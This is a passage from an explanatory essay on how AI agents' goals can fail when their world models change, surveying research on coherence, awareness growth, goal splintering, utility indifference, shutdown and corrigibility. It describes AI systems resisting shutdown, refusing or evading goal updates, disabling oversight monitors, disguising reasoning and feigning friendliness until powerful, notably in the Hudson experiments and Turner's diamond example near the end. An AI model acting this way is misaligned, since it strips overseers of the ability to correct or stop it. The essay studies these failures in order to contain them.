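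The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied with a small theorem. Let $f(x,y)$ be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation $x$ to situation $y$, and suppose that no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from A to B, and from B to C, then $f(C,A)$ must be negative, meaning that it would demand payment to go back from C to A. Otherwise the round trip would cost it money. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but said that it rules out only cycles and doesn't show that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah answered that an English description of a theorem usually leaves out some of its conditions. They agreed about the mathematics in the end, but not about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

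As Shah acknowledged, his theorem assumes that the agent can put a number on every move and that these numbers don't change. A robot going through an ontological shift may violate both assumptions.

Another critic, commenting on *There are no coherence theorems*, found completeness a reasonable assumption and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system without it. Such a system could avoid exploitation by following Thornley's policy, but that isn't evidence that anyone would build one. Some researchers do want to give AI systems incomplete preferences on purpose, so that they won't resist being shut down. Another reply is that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to make commitments that fill them, because they will otherwise end up with worse options. That prediction is reasonable for an agent that compares each offer only with what it currently holds,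 but an agent that follows Thornley's policy also remembers what it gave up.

Thornley seems right that an agent need not lose anything by having a gap in its preferences. But an ontological shift is a bad time to rely on his policy. The robot may not know what offers are coming, and it has to recognize the jar of 29 coins as a worse version of something it gave up when it had its old concepts. If its model now contains only particles, it may not be able to make that comparison.

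### Logical induction

A reasoner can also be inconsistent because it hasn't finished thinking. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so the laws of probability require you to be as sure of it as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who hasn't calculated the digit breaks these laws. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the demand for consistency with a weaker one that a computer can meet.

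"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. A reasoner that is 75% sure of a statement has to buy and sell its shares at 75 cents. The reasoner can change its prices every day while a slow process proves one theorem after another.

A trader exploits the reasoner if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues define this using every value that the trader's holdings could have, given what the slow process has proved so far. These values must have a lower bound but no upper bound. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its trades on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

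Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day will make 50 cents a day once the proof appears, so this reasoner isn't a logical inductor. If the reasoner instead corrected the price to \$1 after 100 days, the trader would make \$50 in total.

Traders can also profit from inconsistency between statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it can be proved that at least one of two statements is true, but neither can be proved by itself. Their probabilities should add up to at least 100%, but the reasoner prices them at 20 and 30 cents. A trader can buy ten shares of each for \$5, knowing that together they are worth at least \$10. If the reasoner offered these prices every day, the trader's profits would have no limit, so a logical inductor must eventually stop offering them.

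Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets their criterion. They prove that a logical inductor's prices converge over time and are consistent in the limit. On any particular day, though, the prices may be inconsistent. You could replace the first thousand days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because changing prices on a finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets the criterion.

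This is a formal case in which inconsistency is tolerable as long as the reasoner doesn't keep losing from it forever. It resembles the endpoint view, but the end may be very far off. The criterion requires that no efficient trader's profit can grow forever, but it doesn't limit how much the reasoner can lose before its prices improve. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and say it isn't a method for making decisions.

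Logical induction also concerns beliefs, not goals. A proof may eventually expose a false belief about mathematics, but no proof will ever show the robot that copper wire isn't a coin. The trader with the three jars can make the robot pay until it drops one of its two rules, but dropping either would end the losses, so the losses don't determine which one it should drop.

### When a new possibility comes to mind

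A logical inductor works in a fixed formal language, so it never has to deal with a new concept. Philosophers and economists have studied what should happen to a person's beliefs when they think of something for the first time, which they call awareness growth. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same. If $P$ gives the agent's probabilities before the new idea and $P^+$ gives them afterwards, then for any two of the incompatible possibilities it had already considered,

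$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}$$

For example, suppose the robot finds a button and thinks there is a 60% chance that it came from somebody's pocket and a 40% chance that it fell off a shirt. Then it thinks of the child who collects buttons, and gives that explanation a 50% chance. Under reverse Bayesianism, it should now give the pocket 30% and the shirt 20%, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

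This is often sensible, but Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that it isn't a general requirement. In one of their examples, your partner says she has to work late, and then you see her enter your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair, not just good friends. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a good friendship, and it seems reasonable for the ratio of the two probabilities to change in this way.

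One could try to save the rule by splitting the example into two steps, where you first think of the party and keep the old ratio, then change the ratio because you have learned something. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the two steps that would explain the change.

Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* describes a simpler counterexample by Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob when you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it's equally likely to be Bob or his landlord. Bob is a tenant, so you are also 50% sure that the singer is a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" must stay equally likely, you have to give the second tenant no chance of being the singer.

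The corridor agent ran into the same difficulty when two descriptions of its target square picked out different squares in the longer corridor. A rule that preserves the old relationships provides no way to identify which of them was an accident of the old model. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) uses Mahtani's cases to argue that we need an account of how the set of possibilities changes before we can define a rule for extending beliefs to the new set.

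To test whether a bookmaker could enforce some other rule, Pettigrew adapted the standard arguments for Bayes' rule to awareness growth. Some of these arguments evaluate a plan for responding to whatever you might learn, but you can't consciously plan for the idea of a second tenant before you have it. One of the betting arguments does imply that your present beliefs should be a weighted average of the beliefs you might come to have. This rules out very little. If you are 50% sure that someone is on the political left, a new idea may raise this to 58%, as long as some other idea could have lowered it to 42%. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains our response to new ideas much less than our response to new evidence.

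An agent can even be certain that its beliefs will change a lot and still be safe from a Dutch book. In an example from *Beyond Uncertainty*, you are deciding whether to go to the beach. You give a 40% chance to sun, 40% to cloud and 20% to some kind of weather you haven't thought of. You expect that once you think of it, you will give either 60% to sun and 20% to cloud or the reverse, with equal probability. Your average future belief in sun is 40%, the same as now, so a bookmaker can't exploit the change.

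These results offer little guidance on how goals should change. Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic values as given, so even a complete theory of awareness growth based on their approach wouldn't determine what the robot should want once it becomes aware of particles.

### Rationality one moment at a time

In *Time-slice rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2015) rejects the demand for consistency over time altogether. Lenman quotes the view's two claims in *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's later book. The first is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. The second is that when you work out what you ought to think now, your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times count in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

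Hedden would replace Bayes' rule with a rule about what to believe given your current evidence, and Reflection with a rule of deferring to people you consider experts. Under the second rule, you should trust your later self if it will be better informed, but not if it will be on drugs.

On Hedden's view, the robot that wants coins on Monday and buttons on Tuesday is like two roommates who keep paying to change the thermostat. Together they waste money, but neither has to be irrational. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, uses this view to question whether a rational agent has to avoid diachronic Dutch books at all. The same defense doesn't apply to the robot with the three jars, because its preferences form a cycle at a single moment.

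One objection to Hedden is that his view seems to permit throwing away evidence, because your beliefs afterwards could still fit whatever evidence you had left. The philosopher Abelard Podgorski argues in *A Reply to the Synchronist* that norms over time apply to processes, and that Hedden's arguments don't refute such norms. Reasoning is a process, and it's hard to see how anyone could assess it from a single moment. But even if Podgorski is right, the continuity assumption would need more support, since a norm for good reasoning might well allow a goal to be undefined while the agent works out how to translate it.

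### Loss to the agent and harm to others

An agent caught in a money pump or Dutch book loses by its own standards, which can matter to other people, especially if it is spending their money. Cyclic preferences also give a stranger some control over what the agent does. The trader with the three jars can decide which one the robot ends up with by choosing when to stop making offers. If one of the three options were to leave the front door unlocked, he could stop once the robot had chosen it, and the robot would have paid him for the trades.

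But an agent can do great harm without losing anything itself. A robot with a defined goal and no cycles in its preferences might swap the cat's medicine for a jar of coins, because its goal doesn't mention the cat. One such trade could be worse for the household than thirty rounds of the money pump, even though the robot would gain from it. Likewise, a robot that had fully adopted the copper rule would rank the trader's three jars by weight and so lose nothing to the trader, but it would still pull out the wiring.

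## What an agent does while its goal is undefined, and how that can be contained

The copper rule is one way that translating a goal can go wrong. In 2011 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described five kinds of outcome that might follow if a method like de Blanc's failed in an AI, and rated the danger of each.

| After the shift | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
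|---|---|---|
| The AI can't make sense of the world | Very unlikely | None |
| The goal is scrambled and the AI can't affect its score | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
| The goal is scrambled into something alien that the AI can pursue | People may notice the change | Very high |
| The old goal survives with a lot of noise | People will find it hard to notice | Maximal |
| The old goal survives with a little noise | Some precautions may still work | High |

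Total confusion is unlikely because an AI will usually replace its model after making its own observations and deductions, so it will probably understand the new one. In the second case, scores might depend, for example, on the exact positions of the air molecules in a room. The AI can warm the room but can't control which arrangement of molecules results, so no action looks better than any other. Armstrong expects such an AI to become catatonic.

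An AI with an alien goal that it can pursue is much worse than one whose goal is undefined, because it still has reasons to gather power and to seem friendly until it no longer needs to. People's best hope is that the goal is strange enough for them to notice.

Armstrong considers a new goal that closely resembles the old one even more dangerous. The AI will mostly behave as people expect, so they may not realize that anything has changed. Human values also have many parts, so a goal that gets most of them right can still lead to disaster. In his example, an AI that wants to maximize pleasure over time discovers relativity. It might then accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, or forbid them to move.

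One goal could lead to either, depending on how the AI counts happy years. At 99% of the speed of light, a passenger lives through one year while about seven pass on Earth. If the AI counts the Earth years during which somebody is happy, ten happy years on board are worth about 71. If it counts the happy years people live through before some date on Earth, all travel lowers the total. The two rules gave the same total as long as the AI believed that time passes at the same rate for everyone, just as two descriptions of the third square were equivalent in the four-square corridor.

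A little noise in an agent's goal is less dangerous than a lot because it may leave intact the safety features written into the goal, such as a willingness to accept correction.

The ranking depends heavily on what people can notice. A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that an AI about as clever as a human would see that keeping onlookers happy is useful whatever its goal, so an alien goal might be as hard to spot as a near miss. That seems right for an AI that thinks about how it appears to others, but the ranking is more plausible for a simpler machine.

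### Whether an agent with nothing to gain would stop

The same commenter doubted that an AI would become catatonic because it found its score very hard to influence. It might act on the unlikely possibility that influence is easier than it seems, or gather resources to find out whether it has any. Armstrong replied that he meant a score the AI couldn't influence at all. Someone else answered that nothing is impossible from the AI's point of view, since it might suspect that its own hardware is faulty and investigate. Another reader said that even an AI that cares only about moving one speck of dust by a micrometer, on a distant planet that probably doesn't exist, would take over the universe in case the planet does exist.

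A maximizer stops only if its options are exactly tied, and a one-in-a-billion advantage is enough to break a tie. So Armstrong's second case is safe only under conditions that are hard to guarantee.

Another reply is that an AI may contain parts that plan for themselves, which is a problem even if the tie is exact. Suppose the AI has built a subsystem to manage its memory, which pursues small goals of its own but is normally subordinate to the AI's main goal. If the main goal fails, the memory manager may keep working. The part of the AI that rewrites its code may also keep working and, without the main goal to guide it, may follow the memory manager's goals instead. The AI then becomes an agent whose purpose is to manage memory.

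The loose-change robot might have a routine that normally interrupts its search for coins once a day to keep its battery charged. With no search to interrupt, the routine might make the robot push the sofa aside to reach the socket, unplug the freezer to make room and stay there all day. The robot could do all of this without having a coherent overall goal.

According to the reply, a harmless shutdown has to be designed in. An ordinary agent that imagines losing its goal would expect to want nothing in particular afterward, not even to shut down. Its designers would have to give it, in advance, a preference for shutting down quietly if that happened. They would also have to keep it from treating quiet as a new goal to maximize, which might lead it to silence others.

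### A shutdown triggered by an undefined goal

In the simplest such design, the program cuts power to the motors whenever the scoring rule fails to return a number. The robot has something like this by accident, since its program stops when the scoring rule throws an error.

A programmer annoyed by the crashes could easily remove this protection by giving a default score of zero to every outcome the robot can't score. If the robot couldn't score any outcomes, all its actions would tie. But if it could still score some, the default would affect which action it chose. Suppose the robot loses a point for each coin left on the floor. It would then score higher by bringing about something it couldn't classify than by leaving a few coins there.

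The check also catches only one kind of failure. It would miss AIXI-atomic and the robot with the copper rule, because both have scores for everything they can imagine. By Armstrong's ranking, it would stop the agent in some of the safer cases but not in the near misses.

Stopping can also do harm, for example if a robot stops while holding a pan of hot oil. Its designers need a shutdown routine that puts the pan down, which requires the robot to still recognize a pan.

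This design allows the agent's goal to be undefined for a time, but it still requires some continuity. The check, the shutdown routine and any concepts the routine uses have to keep working during that time.

### How people manage

Most people know that the world is made of particles and still pick up coins. Wei Dai, who invented the loose-change robot, thinks this is because we don't fully switch to the particle model. In his view, we keep our everyday model of the world and the values that go with it, and add rules of thumb for when to use modern physics to improve a prediction.

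In that everyday picture, Dai suggests, the basic things are oneself, other people and inanimate matter, and pain is something like a label attached to a person. Being selfish is easy in this picture because it only requires treating the object labeled "self" differently from the others. An AI whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

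Dai calls the arrangement "rather clever" because it spares us from deciding which movements of particles amount to pain. But he doubts that it would keep working if minds could be copied many times or merged into groups. For example, someone who believes that everyone should have an equal vote has no ready answer when one voter makes a thousand copies of herself. Dai also thinks there may be no principled way to translate our values, in which case some despair would be justified.

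There is only anecdotal evidence about how people fare when the arrangement breaks down. One reader of Dai's post described becoming depressed after concluding that the universe had no meaning. About two weeks later he realized what was wrong, decided that he cared about things simply because he was built to, and was happier than before. This sounds like contained incoherence, though only his picture of what gives life meaning failed, and he could presumably still recognize the people and objects around him. Dai discusses loss of religious faith as another possible case, but thinks it is a mild one at most. A person who loses faith stops believing in gods but still believes in the same people and things.

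### Valuing only in the original model

Designers could copy the human arrangement. A participant in another LessWrong discussion suggested letting an agent build whatever models it needs for prediction but assign value only with the concepts it started with. This differs from AIXI-atomic, which had to predict with the old concepts too. The robot could predict the movements of particles as accurately as its models allowed, then translate those predictions into terms of coins and floors before scoring them.

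One of Dai's readers explained why values stated in everyday terms can already apply to the physical world. Let $m$ be the process by which the world produces your picture of it, and let $V$ be your rule for scoring pictures. Then $V\circ m$ scores states of the world. De Blanc's $U\circ\phi$ has the same form, but $\phi$ has to be fitted to two models, while $m$ already runs inside you.

This works only as long as $m$ stays the same, and a new camera may change it. If the agent expects to score the future with whatever process it will be running by then, it may have an incentive to tamper with that process, much like an agent with a delusion box. And if the agent predicts in terms of particles, it needs a way to turn a *predicted* arrangement of particles into an everyday picture, which is de Blanc's problem again.

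In a milder version of the suggestion, the agent may adopt values written in the new concepts only after finding a translation that gives the same answers to questions of value as the old concepts. This would have protected the robot from the prankster, because a crash gives no answer that could match the old one. It wouldn't have helped the corridor agent, whose two candidate squares both pass the test.

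In either version, the agent never has to be without a goal, but the old model and its connection to the agent's senses have to last as long as the agent does.

### Asking the programmers

An agent that can't tell how to translate its goal could ask someone, such as its programmers. The first difficulty is that "programmer" is also a concept in its model. If the agent understands programmers as things made of classical atoms, it may lose track of them when it discovers quantum fields. It then couldn't ask them what "programmer" means now, because it wouldn't know whom to ask.

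One way to stop the regress is to tell the agent to accept answers from a particular keyboard, so that it doesn't have to recognize a programmer. But the agent must still be able to identify the keyboard after its ontology shifts, and someone else might type on it. If the agent learned what a programmer is from examples, it could use those examples to find the same people again, though the examples would then have to survive the shift.

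Another difficulty is that the agent may prefer not to ask which goal is right. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) describes an agent that is 50% sure it should bake cakes and 50% sure it should kill people. It has time to bake one cake or kill three people, and it can ask which is right before it acts.

Suppose the agent judges every future by its present values, which are split evenly between cake and death. If it doesn't ask which is right, it will cause three deaths, worth $0.5\times3=1.5$. If it asks, it expects to be told "cake" half the time and bake one, worth 0.5. The other half of the time it expects to be told "death" and cause three, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, which is less than 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

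The agent does better if it judges each future by the values that would be correct in that future. Asking is then worth $0.5\times1+0.5\times3=2$, and not asking is still worth 1.5. But if the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, because it will bake one cake. It therefore chooses not to ask, since its values then remain evenly divided and three deaths are still worth 1.5.

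Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Write $C(u)$ for the claim that $u$ is the correct utility function. For every action $a$ and every fact $h$, the rule requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big]=P(C(u)\mid h)$$

The agent must not be able to predict which way an action will shift its values. If it already knows the answer will be "cake", it must value cake now, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

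The condition has to hold for every fact, because an agent can also have an incentive to avoid learning something that mixes fact and value. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, where the two things are cake and death, but doesn't yet know which is easier to make. It plans to make three of whichever is easier, for an expected value of 1.5. If it learned that the right choice was the harder one, it would make one of that, worth 1, so it would avoid finding out. The agent doesn't know whether the answer would favor cake or death, so a rule that covered only its overall confidence in each would miss the problem.

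Armstrong says it isn't clear how to build an agent that obeys the rule, and that the rule may be too strict to be useful. An ontological shift makes building one harder, because the agent would need probabilities for readings of its goal that it can't yet formulate.

### Becoming cautious when concepts stop fitting

An agent can ask for help only if it notices that it needs some. In his later work on "model splintering", Armstrong tried to define when a change of model leaves a goal ambiguous. In his scheme, a model consists of a set of features (such as color or temperature), a set of environments in which the model is valid, and probabilities that connect the features. A refinement of the model covers at least the same environments and is better in some way, such as accuracy.

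Let $q$ take each environment in the new model to the old environment it corresponds to, where there is one. A reward function $R^*$ in the new model carries over the old reward $R$ if

$$R^*(e)=R(q(e))$$

for all such environments $e$. Many functions can satisfy this. The goal splinters when two or more natural candidates agree on all the old cases but disagree on new ones.

Armstrong illustrates this with a classifier that has seen only red, smooth cubes and blue, furry eggs. Its reward is the number of red objects, but counting smooth objects or cubes would give the same total. Once a red, furry cube appears, the three counts no longer all match. A new feature doesn't always make the goal ambiguous. If the agent learns to distinguish red from reddish purple, but all the cubes are one or the other and all the eggs are some shade of blue, the goal is as clear as before.

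Armstrong proposes that an agent should become more cautious as its goal splinters, and ask for human feedback when this happens. One form of caution is to judge each plan by its worst result under any reading of the goal. Suppose the robot can't tell whether "coin" means money or anything containing copper. Picking up a penny succeeds under both readings, but stripping the wiring fails under the first, so the robot leaves the wiring alone.

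The corridor agent would lose nothing by being cautious, because moving back and forth between its two candidate squares is the best it can do under either reading of its goal. One plan is rarely best under every reading. An agent whose readings conflict everywhere would have no acceptable plan, and doing nothing would be unsafe if it was driving a car.

The method also depends on which readings of a goal count as "natural". Any goal has silly alternatives that disagree with it about some case, such as "count the red objects except this one". Armstrong therefore has to ignore complicated readings and small disagreements, but an agent that ignores too much will miss a real disagreement. In the comments, one researcher warned against expecting any measure of uncertainty to catch every dangerous situation. Armstrong answered that detection would be a matter of degree.

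Armstrong also found that a goal can splinter without any single step revealing it. Suppose an agent moves from its training room to the wider world while it can still see only color. The goal "count red objects" carries over naturally, and it carries over again when the agent later learns to perceive shape. But an agent that entered the wider world already able to perceive both color and shape would see that the original reward might have been for cubes rather than for red objects. Armstrong concludes that an agent should compare each new model with the one it was trained on, not with the previous one. The agent therefore has to keep a record of its training through every change, along with the procedure for comparing models and some idea of what a cautious action is.

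### Changing a goal without resistance

Once the people responsible for an agent have decided what its goal should be in the new model, they still have to install that goal. The agent may resist because it judges the change by its present goal. Armstrong proposes utility indifference, which compensates the agent so precisely that it has no reason to care whether the change happens.

He first applied the idea to an off button. The shutdown signal travels along a wire, and a random event very occasionally blocks it. The designers rewrite the agent's utility function so that each world in which the signal gets through has the same value as the otherwise identical world in which it is blocked. The agent then behaves as if it thought the signal would always be blocked, though it has no false beliefs.

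The extension to changes of goal works in a similar way. An agent that maximizes $u$ receives a signal to maximize $v$ instead. Its new utility function is

$$v-\mathbb{E}(v\mid u\to v)+\mathbb{E}(u\mid u\to u)$$

where $u\to v$ means that the signal gets through and $u\to u$ means that it is blocked. Suppose the robot expects to find 300 coins if it keeps its goal, or 2,000 buttons if the owner changes its goal to buttons. After the change, its utility is the number of buttons it finds, minus 2,000, plus 300. On average that is 300, exactly what it would expect if nothing changed. So the robot has no reason to encourage or prevent the signal. Once it has the new goal, the two constants make no difference to its choices, and it simply collects buttons.

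Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely on $u$ before the change and purely on $v$ after it. Suppose the robot's goal will change from coins to buttons on Wednesday, and it can collect 10 coins on Tuesday or 12 on Friday, but not both. It will wait for Friday, because the compensation counts the coins it *would* have collected if its goal had stayed the same. But on Friday it wants buttons, so it never collects the coins. It would also burn 2,000 buttons on Tuesday for one extra coin, although it knows it will want buttons from Wednesday on.

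The agent is also indifferent to the equipment that makes the change possible. As Armstrong notes, an agent that needs raw materials may dismantle the off button. It may also build other agents that lack the mechanism for changing goals. The agent needs a separate reason to preserve the mechanism, and that reason also has to survive the change of model.

The formula has a further problem in an ontological crisis, because it requires the agent to calculate its expectations for both goals. After the prank, the robot can't calculate how many coins it would find, so the compensation is undefined. Utility indifference therefore suits a change of goal made before the old concepts fail.

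Designers might avoid this by giving the robot a temporary goal. They could switch it from collecting coins to keeping its motors off, replace its world model, and then switch it to a coin-collecting rule written in terms of particles. Each switch would use Armstrong's compensation, and the robot would be harmless in between. "Keep the motors off" would have to mean the same thing in both models, which is easier to arrange for motors than for coins. But if the robot pursued even this goal too hard, it might barricade itself in a cupboard to keep its motors off.

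### A gap instead of a tie

Thornley, who argued that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid a sure loss, also wants to use such preferences to make agents accept shutdown. He starts from theorems suggesting that this is hard if preferences are complete. Suppose the robot has complete preferences and is exactly indifferent between shutting down tonight and running until Friday. If it would find one more coin by Friday, it prefers to keep running and may resist shutdown. If shutting down tonight becomes slightly better instead, it may try to get itself shut down. The robot is safe only when the two options are exactly tied, which designers will rarely achieve.

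Armstrong's compensation is meant to produce this tie by calculation. Thornley would instead train the agent to have a gap in its preferences. The robot would prefer some ways of spending the time until Friday to others, but it would have no preference between a history that ends tonight and one that ends on Friday, even if one of them included an extra coin.

This would be useful during an ontological shift because small errors in the agent's scores would no longer give it a reason to resist. But the agent must still be able to tell how long a history is and what counts as its end. A robot that came to think of itself as a program with a backup copy in the cloud might conclude that switching off its body wasn't shutdown.

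How hard it is to design an agent that accepts shutdown depends partly on how much we require of it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers only agents that must accept shutdown when their actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe, and that pursue their goals competently the rest of the time. It argues that the informal and formal arguments that such agents are hard to design both need substantial extra assumptions and evidence. The theorems about exact ties therefore don't by themselves show that an agent can't be contained while its goal is undefined.

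### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives a method for converting almost any goal into one that leads an agent to accept correction. Hudson criticizes Thornley's approach because it can reduce performance, and because an agent that compares only histories of the same length acts as if it were certain to survive a shutdown command, even when the chance is tiny.

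Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if updates sent through designated channels were guaranteed not to change the goal. His method first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing them in other ways. The method then rewards the agent as if it had refused, whether or not it did, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

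In symbols, let $Q_G(s,a_0)$ be the total reward the agent would expect under its original goal $G$ if, in state $s$, it took action $a$ and refused any update. The new reward is

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{I}(i=1)$$

where $i$ is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them, $\mathbb{I}(i=1)$ is 1 when it accepts and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ is the bonus. The agent maximizes only its immediate reward, but because that reward is a forecast of long-term success, it can still carry out long plans.

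Suppose a robot gets 10 points for reaching a target. The direct route crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. A detour to a button that disables the tile costs one point. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are as follows:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
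| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot goes directly and refuses to shut down. If its designers only forbid it to refuse, it presses the button first. Under the transformed goal, it goes directly and accepts shutdown.

Hudson proves that the transformation makes a goal corrigible without reducing performance before the first update request, and that no other corrigible goal performs better. The agent also lets people interrupt it during an action. The proofs assume that the agent's survival has no value in itself under the original goal, and that an action has the same effects on the world regardless of the agent's goal. An extended version penalizes the agent for creating other agents that aren't corrigible, but it assumes that the designers already know which actions would create such agents.

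Hudson tried the method in two small simulated worlds. In the first, the agent had to disable an unauthorized source of shutdown signals but leave the authorized one alone. It usually did so with the transformed goal, but almost never with ordinary training, with extra rewards for updates, or when its program forced it to accept updates. In the second, the agent collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered an update to its goal. Large rewards for updates worked about as well as the transformation there, except that the agent sometimes passed up ripe fruit to get updated.

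He also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that they would be shut down if a monitor caught them planning to cheat. When he told the models that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When he told them to pursue the transformed version of the same goal, the figure fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated 92% of the time, as expected, because the method changes only how an agent responds to correction. The models had only read instructions to pursue the new goal, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do after training on it.

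In an ontological crisis, the weak point is $Q_G$, because the agent works it out from the original goal, $G$. If $G$ is undefined in the new model, so is $Q_G$. A designer could treat the missing values as equal, so that the agent would choose by the bonus alone and accept updates, which is an attractive way to fail. But if the shift scrambles $G$ instead of leaving it undefined, the agent will pursue the scrambled goal until someone corrects it. Hudson acknowledges that an agent can do significant damage before anyone asks it to stop, and that it may block a shutdown as a side effect of doing something else. For example, a robot with the copper rule might strip out the cable that carries the shutdown signal without trying to avoid correction.

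### Which part has to stay the same

Each of these designs requires only a particular part, rather than the whole goal, to stay defined, consistent and unchanged throughout a shift. Depending on the design, that part is an error check, a keyboard, a record of training or a designated channel.

This narrowing helps a good deal because designers can choose the fixed part. A goal that serves people may have to refer to things as hard to define as pain or friendship, since designers don't choose what people care about. But they can make a correction channel a particular wire carrying a particular voltage. Some safeguards, such as a timer that cuts the robot's power after an hour, need no concepts at all and work just as well whether the robot believes in coins or in quantum fields.

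But a timer works only if the agent leaves it alone, and the robot can change its own parts, including the timer. If the robot has a reason to protect the timer, its new model must contain something it recognizes as the timer, so this small piece of its goal needs rebinding too. Without such a reason, the robot will take the timer apart once it finds a use for the components.

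## Whether concepts change gradually enough for values to follow

The loose-change robot lost its goal because a prankster replaced its whole model of the world at once. An AI that learns from experience may never change that abruptly. If its concepts shift a little at a time, and its values stay usable after each shift, it might move from a model of classical atoms to one of quantum fields without its goal ever becoming undefined. Some researchers expect this because of shard theory, an account of how people and trained neural networks come to have values.

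### Values as many small influences

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes it as the view that values are shards, or influences on decisions that past rewards created and particular situations activate. Suppose a friend smiles at your joke and the smile activates your brain's reward system. Your brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet up or to tell the joke. After many such rewards, you lean towards plans that involve friends, at least in situations that bring friends to mind.

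In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope adds that values affect which plans occur to people. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out. An explosion that threw her body clear would also get her out, but it doesn't come to mind.

An agent like this has no single scoring rule whose failure would leave it without any goals. Pope makes a similar claim about ontologies. He thinks a mind has a probability distribution over many ontologies, which varies with context, and draws on whichever one seems to suit the situation. A student who learns quantum mechanics starts to give weight to a new ontology in the laboratory. In the kitchen she still thinks in terms of cups and chairs, and her values about them work as they did before. Pope describes this change as the distribution spreading to a new region. Because this happens throughout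 learning, the values a person already has can usually adapt. He thinks this explains why people cope so well with new physics, even though evolution could not have prepared them for it.

The argument about ontological crises assumes a moment when one model replaces another, as $O_1$ replaces $O_0$ for de Blanc's agent. If Pope is right, there is usually no such moment, and the agent keeps using the old ontology for the things it already cares about while it learns what they look like in the new one.

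Wei Dai also observed that people keep their everyday model when they learn physics, but he saw this as an arrangement that could break down. Pope thinks it results from learning in general and so should apply to AI systems too. His main evidence is that people rarely seem to have ontological crises. But quantum mechanics is an easy test, because hardly anyone has values about particles. A harder case is someone who wanted above all to do God's will and then stopped believing in God. She can't keep using the old ontology in the contexts that mattered most to her, because those are where she has rejected it.

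Training gives another reason to expect gradual change in neural networks. Developers usually use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers, or weights, to slightly reduce its errors. A reader of Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025), an annual update on his research, argues that this method can find a complicated solution only in pieces. If a solution has 1,000 parts and none helps until all are in place, the time needed grows like $e^{1000c}$ for some constant $c$, so in practice the network never finds it. If the network can learn the solution in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the time grows only like $e^{50c}$.

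The reader hadn't tested this or worked out the mathematics properly. He also described a network that learns two separate mechanisms and then a smaller piece that joins them into one. Learning that small piece could sharply change the network's behavior. The argument also covers only a single network in continuous training. A company that replaces one AI model with another may give an agent a new set of concepts overnight, as the prankster did.

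### Teaching an AI to want diamonds

Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, describes training that he thinks could produce an AI that wants diamonds, though he invents many of the details. The AI only has to make a lot of diamonds, not as many as possible, and Turner allows it to kill everyone because the exercise is purely about aiming an AI at a target.

The AI first learns a general model of the world from a large dataset. It then learns to act by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. By now it should have a concept of diamond that it uses to make predictions. The trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching a sapphire, a group of chairs or a shiny white object. The simplest change to the network that fits these rewards is probably something like "if there is a diamond, move towards it", using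 the concept it already has. The AI doesn't yet know that it is in training, so it can't fake the right behavior.

The tasks then get harder. The AI plays simulated chess and solves mazes, always with a diamond at the end. It picks up other motives, such as a taste for winning games, but only diamonds are present every time it gets a reward. Meanwhile it keeps learning about the world and forming more advanced concepts, any of which could in principle replace "diamond" in guiding its actions. Turner expects the diamond concept to survive because the AI already earns its rewards by using it, so switching to another concept would add little reward. He also thinks nobody needs to define diamond exactly, since the AI will aim for typical diamonds.

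Eventually the AI understands its own training and realizes that further updates could make it care less about diamonds. It guards against this for the same reason Gandhi refuses the pill. It can test an update on a copy of itself, refuse any update whose effects it can't interpret, and restore an earlier version of itself if its values have drifted.

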